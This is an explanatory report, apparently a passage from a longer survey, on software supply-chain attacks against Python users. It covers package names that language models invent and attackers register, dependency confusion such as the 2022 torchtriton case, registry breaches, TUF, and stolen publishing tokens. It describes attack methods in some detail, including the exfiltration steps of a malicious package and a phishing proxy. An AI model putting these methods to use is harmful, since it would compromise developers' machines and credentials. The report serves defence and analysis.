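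Churilov also found 104 names that all five models invented, 88 of them for PyPI, so one malicious package could reach users of every model tested. Finding such names through a study of this size costs only about $1,160 in fees to the model providers. PyPI's rules block some of the names, but when Churilov sent PyPI an earlier version of the list, its security team replied that 41 could still be registered.

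So far few people seem to have taken advantage of this. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 had been registered about six months later. One of these is known to have carried malware, but Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others. The list of shared names had been public by accident for most of that time. Names on it were registered no more often than the rest, although the study could have detected only a large increase.

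Churilov's models answered without looking anything up. A coding agent that can run commands and search the web could check whether a package exists before recommending it, but this is a weak defence because an attacker may already have registered the name. Trend Micro's *Slopsquatting* describes an agent that hit an error in its own code and suggested installing starlette-reverse-proxy to fix it. The installation failed only because nobody had registered that name. According to *Names Can Hurt* (2026), half of the names that small local models invent are already on PyPI, as low-quality squats or look-alikes. An agent therefore needs some evidence that the package is the right one, such as a link from the project's own website.

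Invented names can also spread without an attacker's help. A language model writing instruction files for coding agents apparently merged the names of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod, into react-codeshift. In January 2026 Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, registered that name on npm before anyone else could. By then it had reached 237 code repositories, and agents were still trying to install it every day, according to TechTarget's *Slopsquatting explained*.

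The clearest malicious case, also on npm, is the package unused-imports. Xygeni's *Slopsquatting Evolution* reports that models mistakenly generate this name instead of eslint-plugin-unused-imports. Installations continued even after npm placed the package under a security hold. However, a person could easily shorten the real name in the same way, so the attacker may not have got the idea from a model.

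### Misleading names compared with hijacked packages

Most packages with misleading names reach few people. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites typosquats from Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group, that had 300 to 1,200 downloads each. A package can accumulate more if nobody notices it. Toda and Mori mention one that stole credentials for Amazon's cloud and had 37,100 downloads between March 2021 and November 2024, or roughly 840 a month. These figures probably overstate the number of victims because they include downloads by mirrors and scanners, as the DeepSeek case shows.

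A fake package reaches few people because each victim, or a tool acting for them, has to choose the wrong name. A hijacked package doesn't depend on that mistake, because its existing users' installers may fetch the malicious version as an ordinary update. The malicious version can also spread through packages that depend on the hijacked one, whereas a new fake normally has no dependents. Vulners' *MAL-2026-2144 Malicious code in litellm (PyPI)* records that attackers uploaded malicious versions of LiteLLM in 2026. Checking the package name would not have protected users, because those versions were published under the correct name.

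A wrong package name can spread when someone copies it into a place where others will reuse it. The security researcher Lanyado registered an empty Python package under a name that language models often invent. It had more than 30,000 downloads in three months, according to tianpan.co's *The Package Your Agent Hallucinated Now Exists* (2026), and the name ended up in the installation instructions of one of Alibaba's open-source projects. People could then install the wrong package by correctly following a trusted company's instructions.

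A fake package can harm an individual victim as much as a hijacked one can. The DeepSeek fakes stole environment variables, which on some developers' machines include a publishing token, so even a fake with only a few dozen victims could start the cycle of token theft that PyPI described.

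## The same name on two indexes: the PyTorch nightly compromise

In dependency confusion, the user requests the correct package name, but the installer takes a package with that name from the wrong index. This can only happen if the installer searches more than one index. Typosquatting, by contrast, relies on the user requesting the wrong name.

Many machine-learning developers are in this position. A framework often needs a separate build for each kind of graphics processor, and Stufft (2023), in *PEP 708*, explains that the labels on Python's wheels cannot express such differences. Projects therefore put these builds on indexes of their own and ask users to add those indexes to their settings. PyPI's limits on file size are another reason for extra indexes, according to Sarahan (2024), in *PEP 766*. (A PEP is a formal proposal to the Python community, and both of these concern installers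 that use several indexes.)

### How pip chooses between two indexes

According to pip's developer documentation, *Finding and choosing files (index and PackageFinder)*, pip combines the files from all of a user's configured indexes into a single list before it chooses a version. It then drops the files that don't suit the machine or the request. It has no record of which index the user intended, and it ranks the remaining files without regard to where they came from.

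Suppose the team behind the summarising program writes a package called docsum-tools for its own use and puts version 1.4.0 on the company's index. The team's machines search PyPI as the main index and the company's as an extra one. At first nobody has registered docsum-tools on PyPI, so pip finds only the company's copy. Then a stranger registers the name on PyPI and uploads version 9.0.0. The program requires version 1.3 or later, so both copies qualify, and pip installs the stranger's because its version number is higher.

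A narrower request does not help much, because the stranger can choose a number to fit it:

| Version the program asks for | Stranger's version on PyPI | What pip installs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 or later | 9.0.0 | The stranger's 9.0.0 |
| 1.3 or later, but below 2 | 1.99.0 | The stranger's 1.99.0 |
| Exactly 1.4.0 | 1.4.0 | Either copy |
| 1.3 or later | 9.0.0rc1, a pre-release | The company's 1.4.0, unless the user allows pre-releases |

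In the third case, pip accepts the chosen version from any source, because it is designed on the assumption that different files have different version numbers. The company could break the tie in its favor by adding a local label, as in 1.4.0+docsum. Sarahan notes that a version with such a label ranks above the same version without one, and that PyPI does not accept labeled versions. But a stranger's 1.4.1 would still rank higher wherever the program allowed that version.

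These rules make sense if every index carries the same packages. One participant in *PEP 708*, a forum thread about Stufft's proposal, traces them to an early assumption that indexes would be copies of each other, so users could fall back on a second if the first failed. That assumption does not hold when different people control the same name on different indexes.

### Alex Birsan's demonstration

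In February 2021 the security researcher Alex Birsan showed that this weakness could let an outsider run code inside some of the world's largest technology companies. His article, *Dependency Confusion*, starts from his fascination with "the level of trust we put in a simple command" that installs a package.

The companies referred to their internal packages by name alone. As Packagist's *Preventing Dependency Confusion in PHP with Composer* explains, Birsan published packages with the same names and higher version numbers on the public registries, and the companies' machines installed and ran them. The method worked with the installers for JavaScript, Python and Ruby, and the targets included Apple, Microsoft and dozens of others. Willison's *10th February 2021* (2021) reports that the companies paid Birsan more than $130,000 in rewards for reporting the problem. Birsan credited several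 people who had helped with or inspired the research (Naked Security, *How one man silently infiltrated dozens of high-tech networks*, 2021).

Companies then fixed the problem one code repository or build at a time, according to *Repojacking exposed private repositories through supply-chain compromise*, an entry in CNCF's catalogue of supply-chain attacks, but pip's rule did not change.

### The torchtriton package

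PyTorch publishes nightly builds of its newest code so people can try features before a stable release. In December 2022, the Linux nightlies depended on torchtriton, PyTorch's build of a tool for writing GPU code. PyTorch distributed torchtriton only from its own index, but users had to search that index together with PyPI, where nobody had registered the name.

Somebody then did so and uploaded a copy of the real package with an extra program inside. People who used pip to install the Linux nightly between 25 and 30 December received this copy. PyTorch learned of it at about 4:40 p.m. GMT on Friday 30 December.

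The program collected the machine's name, the user's login name, the current folder, all environment variables, and the addresses of the machine's DNS servers, which look up internet names. It also read the system's list of user accounts, the Git settings, the first 1,000 files in the user's home folder, and everything in the folder where Linux users usually keep SSH keys, which log them in to other machines. It skipped files of 99,999 bytes or more, but SSH keys are far smaller. It sent the data out encrypted and disguised as DNS requests.

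Stable releases of PyTorch were unaffected. On machines with the malicious copy, the malicious program ran only when code imported the triton package, which PyTorch did not do by default. SC Media cites BleepingComputer's count of more than 2,300 downloads. The number of people who lost data may be much smaller, since the program may not have run after every download.

The uploader claimed to be a researcher. A user in *Compromised PyTorch-nightly dependency chain between December 25th and December 30th, 2022*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, quoted the package's PyPI description, which said it was not the real torchtriton and was "uploaded here to discover dependency confusion vulnerabilities." A reply advised against believing this. The uploader later denied malicious intent and said all the collected data was gone, but Wiz's *Malicious PyTorch dependency 'torchtriton' on PyPI* notes that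 nobody had verified the claim.

There are good reasons to doubt the claim that this was research. ReversingLabs points to the effort spent disguising the code and to the sensitive data it took. To prove that the wrong package had been installed, a researcher would have needed little more than the machine's name, not other people's SSH keys. Victims had to respond the same way whether or not the claim was true. Wiz advised them to revoke every secret stored on an affected machine, because a promise to delete a stolen key does not make the key safe to use.

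PyTorch removed from its index all nightly packages that depended on torchtriton, and asked PyPI to delete the malicious version and hand over the name. It also renamed the dependency pytorch-triton and registered the new name on PyPI with a dummy package so that no one else could take it.

### Why pip took the PyPI copy

Accounts of the attack differ on why pip installed the fake package. PyTorch said that "the PyPI index takes precedence". The blogger adamcysec writes in *PyTorch Dependency Confusion Attack* that pip favours the highest version, and that the attacker had given the fake a higher version number than PyTorch's copy.

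pip's documentation settles the general question: "There is no priority in the locations that are searched." pip checks them all and selects the best match by version number. A complaint from a pip user, theherk (2016), shows the same rule at work with the indexes the other way round. This user had made a private index the main one and PyPI the extra one. The private index had version 2.1.0 of a package, PyPI had an unrelated 2.2.0 under the same name, and pip installed the one from PyPI. Another participant replied that this was the correct behaviour.

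PyTorch's remedy also depends on version numbers. According to adamcysec, the dummy pytorch-triton on PyPI was version 0.0.1, lower than any real release. If PyPI took precedence over the nightly index, everyone who installed a nightly build would have received the dummy.

### An attack without a break-in

The attacker did not have to break into PyTorch, PyPI or any user's company to get the malicious package installed. PyTorch's index still offered the real torchtriton. PyPI gave an unused name to the first person who asked, as it normally does, and pip followed its documented rule. The fake also passed pip's hash check.

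The users had relied on a rule that selects the copy with the highest version number. Uploaders choose their own version numbers, so whoever registered the unclaimed name could also ensure that their copy was selected. If trusting people means being exposed to what they do, those who installed the nightly builds trusted everyone who could open a PyPI account, and they could not have learned this from PyTorch's list of dependencies.

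Opinions differ on who was at fault in such cases. CNCF's entry on Birsan's work describes the cause as closest to "Negligence" because companies had configured their installers badly, though it allows that whoever ran the build tools may have made the mistake. Stufft blames the way Python names packages. A name such as torchtriton identifies a package only within a particular index, but installers treat the names from all indexes as one list. Both explanations fit the PyTorch case. PyTorch could have prevented the attack by registering one name, but every other project with its own index would have had to think of the same precaution.

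### Protection that is available now

The attack is still possible because pip's default has not changed. A 2026 package called nvtorch-oot-nightly, which was probably a security test, had the version number 99999.0.1. Such a high number has little use except to outrank another package of the same name, so this may well have been an attempt at dependency confusion against machine-learning developers.

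**Reserved names.** A publisher can register its internal package names on PyPI before anyone else does. Nvidia does this for packages related to CUDA, its software for programming graphics processors, according to PyTorch's forum thread. PyPI generally discourages empty packages, although participants in the *PEP 708* thread expected some leeway for this purpose. Their more serious concern was that anyone who steals the login for the placeholder can upload a higher version and reach the same users. A user who forgets to add the second index will also install the empty placeholder without seeing an error. The publisher could avoid this by yanking the placeholder, which hides it from most installations but keeps the name. Deleting it would free the name for someone else.

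Users can make sure each package comes from only one index by telling pip to search their company's index instead of PyPI. That index then has to supply the public packages too, and Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs told SC Media that companies should keep copies of them there. This suits a large company better than a student who wants to try a nightly build. As Stufft observes, most users do not want to run a server just to install packages safely.

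uv offers a simpler method. A developer can write in the project's settings that torch must come from PyTorch's index, and can mark that index as explicit, so that uv uses it only for packages assigned to it. Astral's *Package indexes*, the guide by uv's developers, gives this very example. The developer still has to know which packages to assign. Lock files with hashes also keep a stranger's copy out, provided that the tool that made the lock file had chosen the right one.

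**Searching in order.** uv protects users even if they don't assign packages to specific indexes. By default, it searches PyPI last, stops at the first index that lists a package, and considers only the versions there. It would install the company's 1.4.0 in all four cases in the table. Sarahan calls this approach index priority and pip's approach version priority.

Index priority has drawbacks. If the first index is slow to add new releases, uv will keep installing an old version while PyPI has a newer one, perhaps with a security fix. A developer who puts PyTorch's index first without marking it as explicit is also limited to the versions of fastapi found there. The protection also used to have a gap, because uv went on to the next index, which could be PyPI, when a login to a private index failed. uv's developers changed this so that the installation fails instead.

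Some users prefer pip's behaviour, so uv added options for it, such as "unsafe-best-match". Sarahan thinks "unsafe" is an unfair description of pip's default, because combining indexes does no harm when the user trusts them all equally. Equal trust makes sense for exact copies of PyPI, but PyTorch's index and PyPI have very different rules about who may publish.

### The rejection of PEP 708

All of these measures require someone to take precautions or choose a particular installer. Stufft proposed PEP 708 in February 2023, less than two months after the torchtriton attack, to protect people who had done neither.

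Under the proposal, an installer that found the same name on two remote indexes would stop with an error unless it had evidence that both listings belonged to one project. An index operator could supply this evidence by declaring that a listing "tracks" a project elsewhere, as piwheels could have done for the PyPI packages it rebuilds. Alternatively, a project's owner could list all the places where the project was available, and the installer would accept the list only if the information at every one of those places was consistent with it.

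With these rules in force, pip would have refused to install torchtriton as soon as the fake appeared. Users would have kept their keys, but they could not have installed the nightly until they told pip which index to use or somebody removed the fake. A stranger could still have blocked installations by registering a name. This seems a much smaller harm than the theft of credentials, and the failed installations would have alerted PyTorch sooner.

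Paul Moore, the pip maintainer responsible for deciding on the proposal, accepted it provisionally. PyPI, pip and at least one other index had to implement it before the acceptance could become final. PyPI added its part in 2024. The developer writing pip's part ran out of time and funding, and no other index implemented it.

A PyPI administrator then checked what projects had entered in the new field for other locations. Of 880 entries, 813 pointed to the project's source code and only 13 to another index. Seven of those 13 came from one user, and most of the rest were broken links. The administrator posted these figures in *Proposal* (Moore, 2026), a thread where Moore argued that the unused standard was holding up other work on dependency confusion and rejected it in April 2026.

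Nobody in the thread identified a fatal technical flaw. One participant said that indexes gained nothing by publishing the information until installers used it, and installers gained nothing by looking for it until PyTorch or piwheels published it. Another suggested starting with Nvidia's index. Moore replied that people could have taken such steps at any time in the previous three years.

Moore hopes index priority will work better, since an installer can adopt it without waiting for anyone else. Stufft had rejected that idea in PEP 708 because Python's developers had spent more than 15 years telling users that the order of indexes meant nothing, and because a wrong order would install the wrong package without warning. Sarahan's PEP 766, still a draft in August 2026, describes both approaches but does not require installers to adopt either.

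pip's maintainers have discussed adding the choice. Ashutosh0x (2026), in *Implement --index-strategy to mitigate dependency confusion*, submitted code in January that would let users make pip stop at the first index with a match. The proposed default was still to search every index for the highest version, so a user who changed nothing would have remained exposed. The code was awaiting approval in February, and the option is not among the highlights of pip 26.2 in PyPA's *Announcement* (2026) that summer.

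## What an attacker could do with the registry itself

In the torchtriton attack, PyPI's systems worked as intended. PyPI served a malicious file because somebody had uploaded it, and it does the same when the uploader uses a stolen token. An attacker who took over PyPI's software and the file storage behind it could do much more. The software controls who may publish, stops anyone from reusing a filename, and provides the hashes that installers check files against, so the attacker could bypass all of these protections.

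The difference matters most for old versions. Someone who controlled the registry could replace last year's version of filelock, which a thief with a stolen token could not do. Pinning the version number would then not protect anyone who downloaded the file again, as build machines and new servers often do.

### What a lock file would catch

A lock file made before the takeover would still let pip detect a replaced file, because the lock file is stored with the developer's own project, where the attacker can't change it. Suppose the attacker replaces one of the filelock package's files on PyPI and changes the hash in the index to match. Without a lock file, pip compares the malicious file with the new hash and accepts it, but a lock file makes pip use the old hash and reject the file.

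| What the attacker does | Without a lock file | With a lock file made earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces a file but not its hash in the index | pip rejects the file | pip rejects the file |
| Replaces a file and its hash | pip installs the malicious file | pip rejects the file |
| Adds a malicious new version | pip installs it by default | pip keeps to the recorded version |
| Hides the newest version, which fixes a flaw | pip installs an older version with the flaw | pip installs the recorded version, which may have the flaw |
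| Sends a malicious file and hash to one user only | pip installs the malicious file | pip rejects the file |

An attack on a single user would be the hardest for anyone else to notice, because the outside researchers who report malware to PyPI would download the clean file.

A lock file made or updated during the takeover gives no such protection, because it records whatever the registry is offering that day.

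### The exposed administrator token

No one is known to have altered PyPI's stored packages by taking over its systems. The most serious known exposure involved a token for GitHub, which hosts the source code for PyPI and Python. The token belonged to Ee Durbin, then the Python Software Foundation's director of infrastructure.

According to PyPI's account, Durbin was working on cabotage, the system that deploys PyPI's code to its servers, and kept reaching GitHub's limit on anonymous requests. To get around it, Durbin put the token into a local copy of cabotage's code. A script was supposed to remove this change before each build, but Python had already saved a compiled copy of the file with the token inside. On 3 March 2023 that copy went onto Docker Hub, a public site for sharing ready-to-run software.

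The token stayed there for more than 15 months. PyPI took the software down on 21 June 2024 for unrelated reasons, and a week later JFrog reported that it had found the token. Durbin revoked it 17 minutes after the report, but until then anyone who had copied it could have used it. The finders' notice on Openwall (2024) gives the token's age as a year and a half and recommends setting an expiry date on every token.

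The token let its holder read, change and administer the GitHub repositories of PyPI, the Python language, the Python Software Foundation and the Python Packaging Authority, the group that maintains pip. In *Leaked GitHub Python Token*, Schneier calls the leak "a disaster that didn't happen" and quotes JFrog's warning about an extremely large supply-chain attack. The token did not give direct access to PyPI's stored packages. To reach them, a thief would probably have had to change PyPI's code and get the change deployed unnoticed.

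Durbin reviewed the available GitHub logs and found no sign of malicious use. That does not rule out earlier misuse, because GitHub's security log for an account goes back only 90 days. Changes to the source code would normally have left a public history too, but reading private repositories would not.

PyPI's reports of unauthorized access mostly concern users' accounts. In the spring of 2024, PyPI froze about 174 accounts after users complained that someone else had turned on two-factor authentication on their accounts. It found no altered packages. In an earlier case, PyPI found that an attacker had used one person's account to take ownership of four projects, again without changing the packages.

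In a case from April 2025, a fault in PyPI's own software meant that people removed from an organization (a shared account for a group of developers) could keep the rights they had through its teams. PyPI checked every instance and found that nobody had used these leftover rights.

### Break-ins at other registries

Outsiders have got further into other registries. In November 2026, attackers ran commands on six servers of Hex.pm, the registry for the programming languages Elixir and Erlang. They used a flaw about ten years old and may have obtained account data and private packages, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploited CVSS 10.0 Hex.pm RCE Flaw to Compromise 6 Package Registry* (2026). Hex found no evidence that they had changed any data. However, Hex does not log database reads, so it cannot tell what the attackers saw (Arghire, 2026, *Hex Package Manager Warns of Potential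 Data Breach*).

Ruby Central, the non-profit that runs the Ruby package registry RubyGems.org, lost control of the registry's most powerful account for 11 days in September 2025. The registry runs on Amazon's cloud, where this "root" account controls everything, including stored packages. On 18 September, Ruby Central told André Arko, who had helped operate the service for years, that it was ending Arko's access. It removed Arko's personal credentials but did not change the shared root password.

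According to Ruby Central's *Rubygems.org AWS Root Access Event*, an unauthorized person changed that password the next morning and reduced authorized users' privileges. Ruby Central noticed only on 30 September, when Arko wrote to say that the access still worked, and regained control about an hour later.

Arko (2025), in *The RubyGems “security incident”*, disputes Ruby Central's account. Arko was the engineer on call, had seen colleagues lose their permissions without a clear explanation, and feared that someone had hacked their accounts. Arko says locking down the cloud account was meant to protect the service, and denies altering anything after learning that the removals were deliberate. Ruby Central found no evidence of altered packages. It later commissioned an independent audit, but reports that the audit was inconclusive because important logs no longer existed.

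One unchanged password was enough to lock a registry's operators out of their own root account. With root access, a malicious person could also have replaced packages directly, whereas a thief with Durbin's token would have had to get a change past other developers unnoticed.

A registry can also leak secrets without a break-in. RubyGems' *Security advisory* (2026) describes a fault in the servers that cache the site's pages near users. For up to an hour, they could give one person's API key to somebody else. The fault affected older versions of the Ruby installer, which still accounted for 18% of the installer's sign-ins. RubyGems found no misuse, but its logs cover only a small part of the period.

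Logs are often incomplete in these cases, so a registry's statement that it found no evidence of tampering may be weaker than it sounds. Developers' old lock files provide a better check for altered packages, because an installer would report an error whenever a replaced file did not match one. Many developers have such files, so a widespread change to popular PyPI packages would be hard to hide for long. A change served to a single user, or made to a package hardly anyone uses, could easily escape this check.

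The people who run registries also install software written by strangers. In May 2026 an attacker copied about 3,800 internal repositories from GitHub, which owns npm. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026) traces the intrusion to an employee's device with a malicious version of Nx Console, a code editor add-on. PyPI is similarly exposed because its own software uses packages from PyPI, so a compromised package could in principle give an attacker a way into the registry that distributes it.

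### Two audits of PyPI

The security company Trail of Bits has audited PyPI twice. In 2023 it spent ten engineer-weeks on cabotage and on Warehouse, the code that runs the PyPI site. PyPI (2023) reports 29 findings, none of high severity. The published breakdown is 8 medium, 6 low and 14 informational, which adds up to 28. According to PyPI's *Security Audit Remediation* (2023), 18 of the findings concerned Warehouse.

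The findings most relevant to a takeover concern cabotage. Someone with permission to build software in cabotage could potentially have gained control of it, and so of what it deployed. Trail of Bits' *Our audit of PyPI* (2023) describes cabotage as less mature than Warehouse, with one active maintainer and no complete set of tests. The audit also found weak hashes, which could have helped an attacker who already had access to PyPI's file storage to confuse its cached copies. After checking PyPI's repairs, the auditors concluded that the remaining problems posed no immediate risk.

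The second audit, completed in April 2026, took six weeks and produced 14 findings (Trail of Bits, *PyPI Warehouse*, 2026). Two were high severity, one medium, seven low and four informational. PyPI fixed twelve and accepted the other two for the time being (PyPI, 2026).

Both high-severity findings concerned PyPI organizations. The first was that any member of an organization could invite any PyPI user to become an owner, because the page that sent invitations checked only whether the member was allowed to view it. The second was that when a project moved between organizations, the old organization's teams kept their access, and the new organization could not see this on the project's page. PyPI searched its records and found that no past transfer had left such access behind.

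These two faults could have let someone publish new versions of another group's packages. That is serious, but a stolen token gives the same power, and the faults would not have let anyone replace files already on PyPI.

The medium-severity finding affected Trusted Publishing, in which a release pipeline presents a one-time credential to PyPI. PyPI deleted its record of each used credential 25 seconds before it stopped accepting that credential. Someone who had intercepted a credential could have reused it during those 25 seconds.

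One of the two accepted findings could help malware avoid detection. PyPI keeps two descriptions of each wheel, one from the upload form and one from inside the file, and never compares them. pip uses the description from the file to choose which dependencies to install, while security tools may read the one from the form. An uploader could therefore make pip install a dependency that those tools would miss. PyPI did not fix this because doing so would require extensive changes to its database and upload handling. The other accepted finding is that someone with a valid API token can still upload from an IP address that PyPI has banned.

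The second audit covered only PyPI's own code and behaviour, so it doesn't show whether the deployment system has become safer since 2023. An audit also can't prove that no serious flaws remain, as Hex's ten-year-old flaw suggests.

### How The Update Framework works

The Update Framework (TUF), which began as research at New York University, lets an installer check a registry's list of files instead of trusting the server that sends it. *PEP 458* (Kuppusamy, Diaz and colleagues, 2013) proposed TUF for PyPI after the Python Software Foundation announced in January 2013 that attackers had broken into Python's wikis. The attack destroyed all the wikis' data but did not affect PyPI.

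Signing each package would not be enough, because an attacker could serve an old version that has a known flaw but a perfectly valid signature. TUF therefore also signs information about which files are current. It divides this work among four roles, each with its own signed file:

- **Root** lists the keys that each role may use, including its own. The installer comes with a copy of this file.
- **Targets** lists the available packages with their sizes and hashes. It can delegate parts of the list to other roles.
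- **Snapshot** gives the current version of every targets list, so that an attacker cannot combine lists from different days.
- **Timestamp** gives the version and hash of the newest snapshot. It expires quickly, so the registry has to keep signing a new one.

To install filelock, pip would first check the timestamp's signature using the keys in the root file that came with pip. If the timestamp had not expired, pip would fetch the snapshot listed in it, then the targets list named in the snapshot, and finally filelock itself, checking each one against the file before it.

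Suppose filelock's maintainers release version 5.1 on Tuesday to fix a serious flaw in 5.0. An attacker controls a mirror, a server that distributes copies of PyPI's files, and wants a company to keep installing 5.0. The attacker can keep serving Monday's copy of the index. Every file it lists is genuine and has the correct hash, so pip, as it currently works, would install 5.0 without an error.

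TUF would leave the attacker with no method that worked for long:

1. The mirror could keep serving Monday's timestamp, but under PEP 458 it would expire after a day, and pip would then refuse to continue.
2. It could serve Wednesday's genuine timestamp with Monday's snapshot, but the snapshot's hash would not match.
3. It could serve a forged timestamp, but this would need a signature from a key that the attacker does not have.

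The company might still install 5.0 for up to a day. After that, it would get an error instead of the old version and could look for another server.

This protection depends on keeping the keys safe. PyPI would need some keys on its servers to sign new uploads automatically. Administrators would keep the root keys offline, where someone who broke into the servers could not read them.

A role can also require signatures from several keys. For example, root might need any three of five keys, each held by a different person. If each key had a 1% chance of theft in a year, and the thefts were independent, the chance of losing at least three would be

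10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001

or about one in 100,000, compared with one in 100 for a single key. The real risk would be higher if the holders shared habits or equipment. If an attacker stole PyPI's online keys, three of the root holders could sign a new root file that revoked them, and installers would accept the change automatically.

### Why PyPI still doesn't use it

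PEP 458 would protect users from compromised mirrors and delivery networks but, as Kuppusamy and colleagues acknowledge, not from someone in full control of PyPI. To make uploads available immediately, PyPI would have to keep online the keys that sign the timestamp, the snapshot and the lists of packages. An intruder could use those keys to sign malicious files, and pip would accept the files until the administrators revoked the keys or the offline roles' signatures expired.

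That would still be useful, because PyPI delivers its files through servers run by another company, Fastly. In August 2026, PyPI traced about two weeks of occasional download errors partly to a misconfiguration at a single Fastly location. This was an accident, but PyPI's users also depend on Fastly to send them the right files, and TUF would let their installers check that it had.

The companion proposal, *PEP 480* (Kuppusamy, Diaz and colleagues, 2014), is meant to cover a takeover of PyPI. Developers would sign their own packages with keys that PyPI never held. An attacker who controlled the registry could not forge a new version of a project signed this way without also stealing a developer's key. New projects would have weaker protection at first, because PyPI would sign their listing with an online key until an administrator moved them to a list signed offline, perhaps once a month.

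Developers would then have to look after signing keys for years, and according to the proposal, they would hardly use signing if they had to do this by hand. Under the proposal, tools would instead generate the key from a second password and sign automatically. Even then, a single unsigned dependency could undo the benefit, because an attacker could replace that package instead. PyPI would also need a recovery process for developers who lost their keys, and an attacker in control of PyPI might be able to abuse that process.

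PEP 458 requires no work from package developers, but it has drawbacks for PyPI and its users. Administrators would have to generate the offline keys on a computer disconnected from any network, back them up securely and destroy any other copies. They would also have to re-sign some of the files every year, and if they missed the deadline, installers that enforced TUF would stop accepting packages from PyPI.

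Users would have to download more data. Kuppusamy and colleagues proposed dividing PyPI's files among 16,384 separate lists so that an installer would need only a few. They estimated that this would add 5–9% to the average download for returning users and 69% for new ones. These estimates date from 2019, when PyPI had about 2.3 million files and index pages. It now has about 9.9 million releases, so the lists would be several times longer unless PyPI divided its files among more lists.

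The biggest obstacle to PEP 458 so far has been implementing it. The proposal was formally approved and the Python Software Foundation found funding, but the volunteers and engineers who wrote the code struggled to get it reviewed. In *PEP 458 current status and next steps (feedback requested)*, De Araujo, Pühringer and Lock acknowledged that even a simplified version would be a drastic change to Warehouse and a lasting burden for its maintainers. They decided instead to build a separate service, RSTUF, that Warehouse could call.

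EuroPython (2024) listed a talk on gradually adding RSTUF to PyPI and noted that PEP 458 was still not in production. Open Source Security (2025) found the same. By November 2026, PyPI had still not announced a launch, and PEP 480, which depends on PEP 458, remained a draft.

Even if PyPI launched TUF, it would not cover the separate indexes that many machine-learning developers use. pip would come with PyPI's root file, but according to *RFC*, a forum thread about adding TUF to pip, other indexes would have to get their own root files to users another way and manage their own keys. TUF would therefore protect someone installing a PyTorch nightly build only if PyTorch adopted it too.

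## Stolen uploader tokens and accounts

Even if PyPI adopted PEP 458, it would still sign and distribute a malicious version uploaded with a stolen token. PyPI accepts an API token, a login to an account with publishing rights, or the short-lived permission that a release pipeline gets through Trusted Publishing as proof of an uploader's identity. Anyone who obtains one of these can publish as that uploader.

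### How attackers get publishing rights

Many projects store a PyPI token on GitHub, where their release pipeline can use it. In September 2025, attackers added code to many projects' pipelines to send stored secrets to an outside server. GitGuardian (2025), a company that looks for leaked secrets, counted 3,325 stolen secrets, most commonly for Docker Hub, GitHub and npm. According to PyPI's *Token Exfiltration Campaign via GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025), the attackers also took some PyPI tokens but do not appear to have used them on PyPI.

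PyPI was slow to cancel the tokens. GitGuardian reported one project on 5 September and emailed about the others the same day, but the email went to PyPI's spam folder and nobody saw it until 10 September. The attackers therefore had at least five days to use any token that its owner had not already replaced.

In November 2025, PyPI (2025) revoked more tokens after a researcher found them exposed by Shai-Hulud, a worm (self-spreading malware) that was attacking npm. Some projects publish JavaScript and Python packages from the same repository, so a thief who gets into it can take tokens for both npm and PyPI. The exposed PyPI tokens were still valid, although their owners had not published anything recently. Outside researchers found the exposed tokens in both cases, but this kind of scanning can only detect tokens that thieves leave in public view.

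PyPI has required two-factor authentication for publishing since the start of 2024, which makes a stolen password much less useful. But this requirement doesn't stop an attacker from using a stolen token, because release pipelines must be able to use tokens when nobody is there to enter a code.

The second factor can also fail at login. In July 2025, package developers received emails asking them to verify their email addresses at pypj.org, one letter off from pypi.org. The fake site forwarded each request to the real PyPI and displayed the pages it returned, so everything except the URL looked right. It could capture a developer's password and one-time code and use both before the code expired. PyPI found that the attackers had obtained four people's logins.

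One of the four accounts could publish num2words, a package that converts numbers to words. The attackers created an API token in that account and uploaded two malicious versions. The owner deleted the first, then found the second along with an unfamiliar token, and removed both. If the owner had overlooked the token, the attackers could have kept publishing.

A security key would have stopped this attack. These keys, which can be USB devices or part of a browser, work only at the web address where the user registered them, so a key registered at pypi.org won't work at pypj.org. PyPI also accepts one-time codes, which lack this protection, so developers who use them are still exposed. A talk at EuroPython (2026) makes the same contrast between keys and codes.

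It took almost two days to get the fake site taken down. A user reported it to PyPI on a Saturday at 17:14 UTC, and the domain's registrar disabled it on Monday at 16:20. Cloudflare, which delivered the site's pages, rejected PyPI's complaints as invalid but added a warning for visitors.

An attacker can also take over the email address that PyPI uses for password resets. If a developer's address is on a custom domain and the developer lets the domain expire, anyone can buy it, receive the developer's mail and reset the PyPI password. According to TechRadar's *PyPl is blocking hundreds of expired domains to halt malware attacks*, an attacker took over the PyPI package ctx this way in 2022 and used it to deliver malware.

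PyPI now checks daily for domains that are about to lapse. According to PyPI's *Preventing Domain Resurrection Attacks* (2025), the owner of an expired domain typically has up to 45 days to renew it at the normal price, then another 30 days to recover it for a higher fee. The domain goes back on sale about five days later. PyPI stops trusting email addresses at the domain when the 30-day period starts, about five weeks before a stranger could buy it, and no longer sends password resets to them. Between early June and mid-August 2025, PyPI stopped trusting more than 1,800 addresses this way.

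These checks matter most for old accounts, since any account active after 1 January 2024 also has a second factor. They do not detect a domain that is transferred to a new owner without expiring. An attacker who controls the developer's email address might also get into the developer's accounts on other services and use those to persuade PyPI's staff that the account recovery request is genuine.

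Some attackers ask the maintainer for publishing rights, as happened with the npm package event-stream in 2018. PyPI's login checks don't prevent this, because the new owner logs in with their own password and second factor.

A maintainer can also turn malicious without any change of ownership. In March 2022, the maintainer of node-ipc, an npm package, added code that overwrote files on computers that appeared to be in Russia or Belarus. The registry then has no stolen credential to revoke, so it can only block or remove the release once somebody notices what it does.

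### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

The attack on LiteLLM in March 2026 began with Trivy, a free scanner from Aqua Security that LiteLLM's developers used to check their software for known flaws. Many projects run Trivy automatically whenever they build a new version.

According to Korolevski and Polkovnychenko (2026), in *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, Trivy's GitHub repository had an automated job that ran code proposed by outsiders and gave it access to the repository's secrets. Attackers used the job to steal a token and took over the repository. Unsafe pipeline settings had also let attackers into Ultralytics, a PyPI project, in 2024.

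On 19 March the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4, which Trivy's release system distributed through the usual channels. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) reports that they also altered two components that run Trivy on GitHub Actions. Projects usually request these components by a label, such as a version number, which anyone who controls the repository can move to different code. The attackers moved 76 of one component's 77 labels to malicious code, so even a project that requested a specific old version could get the malware.

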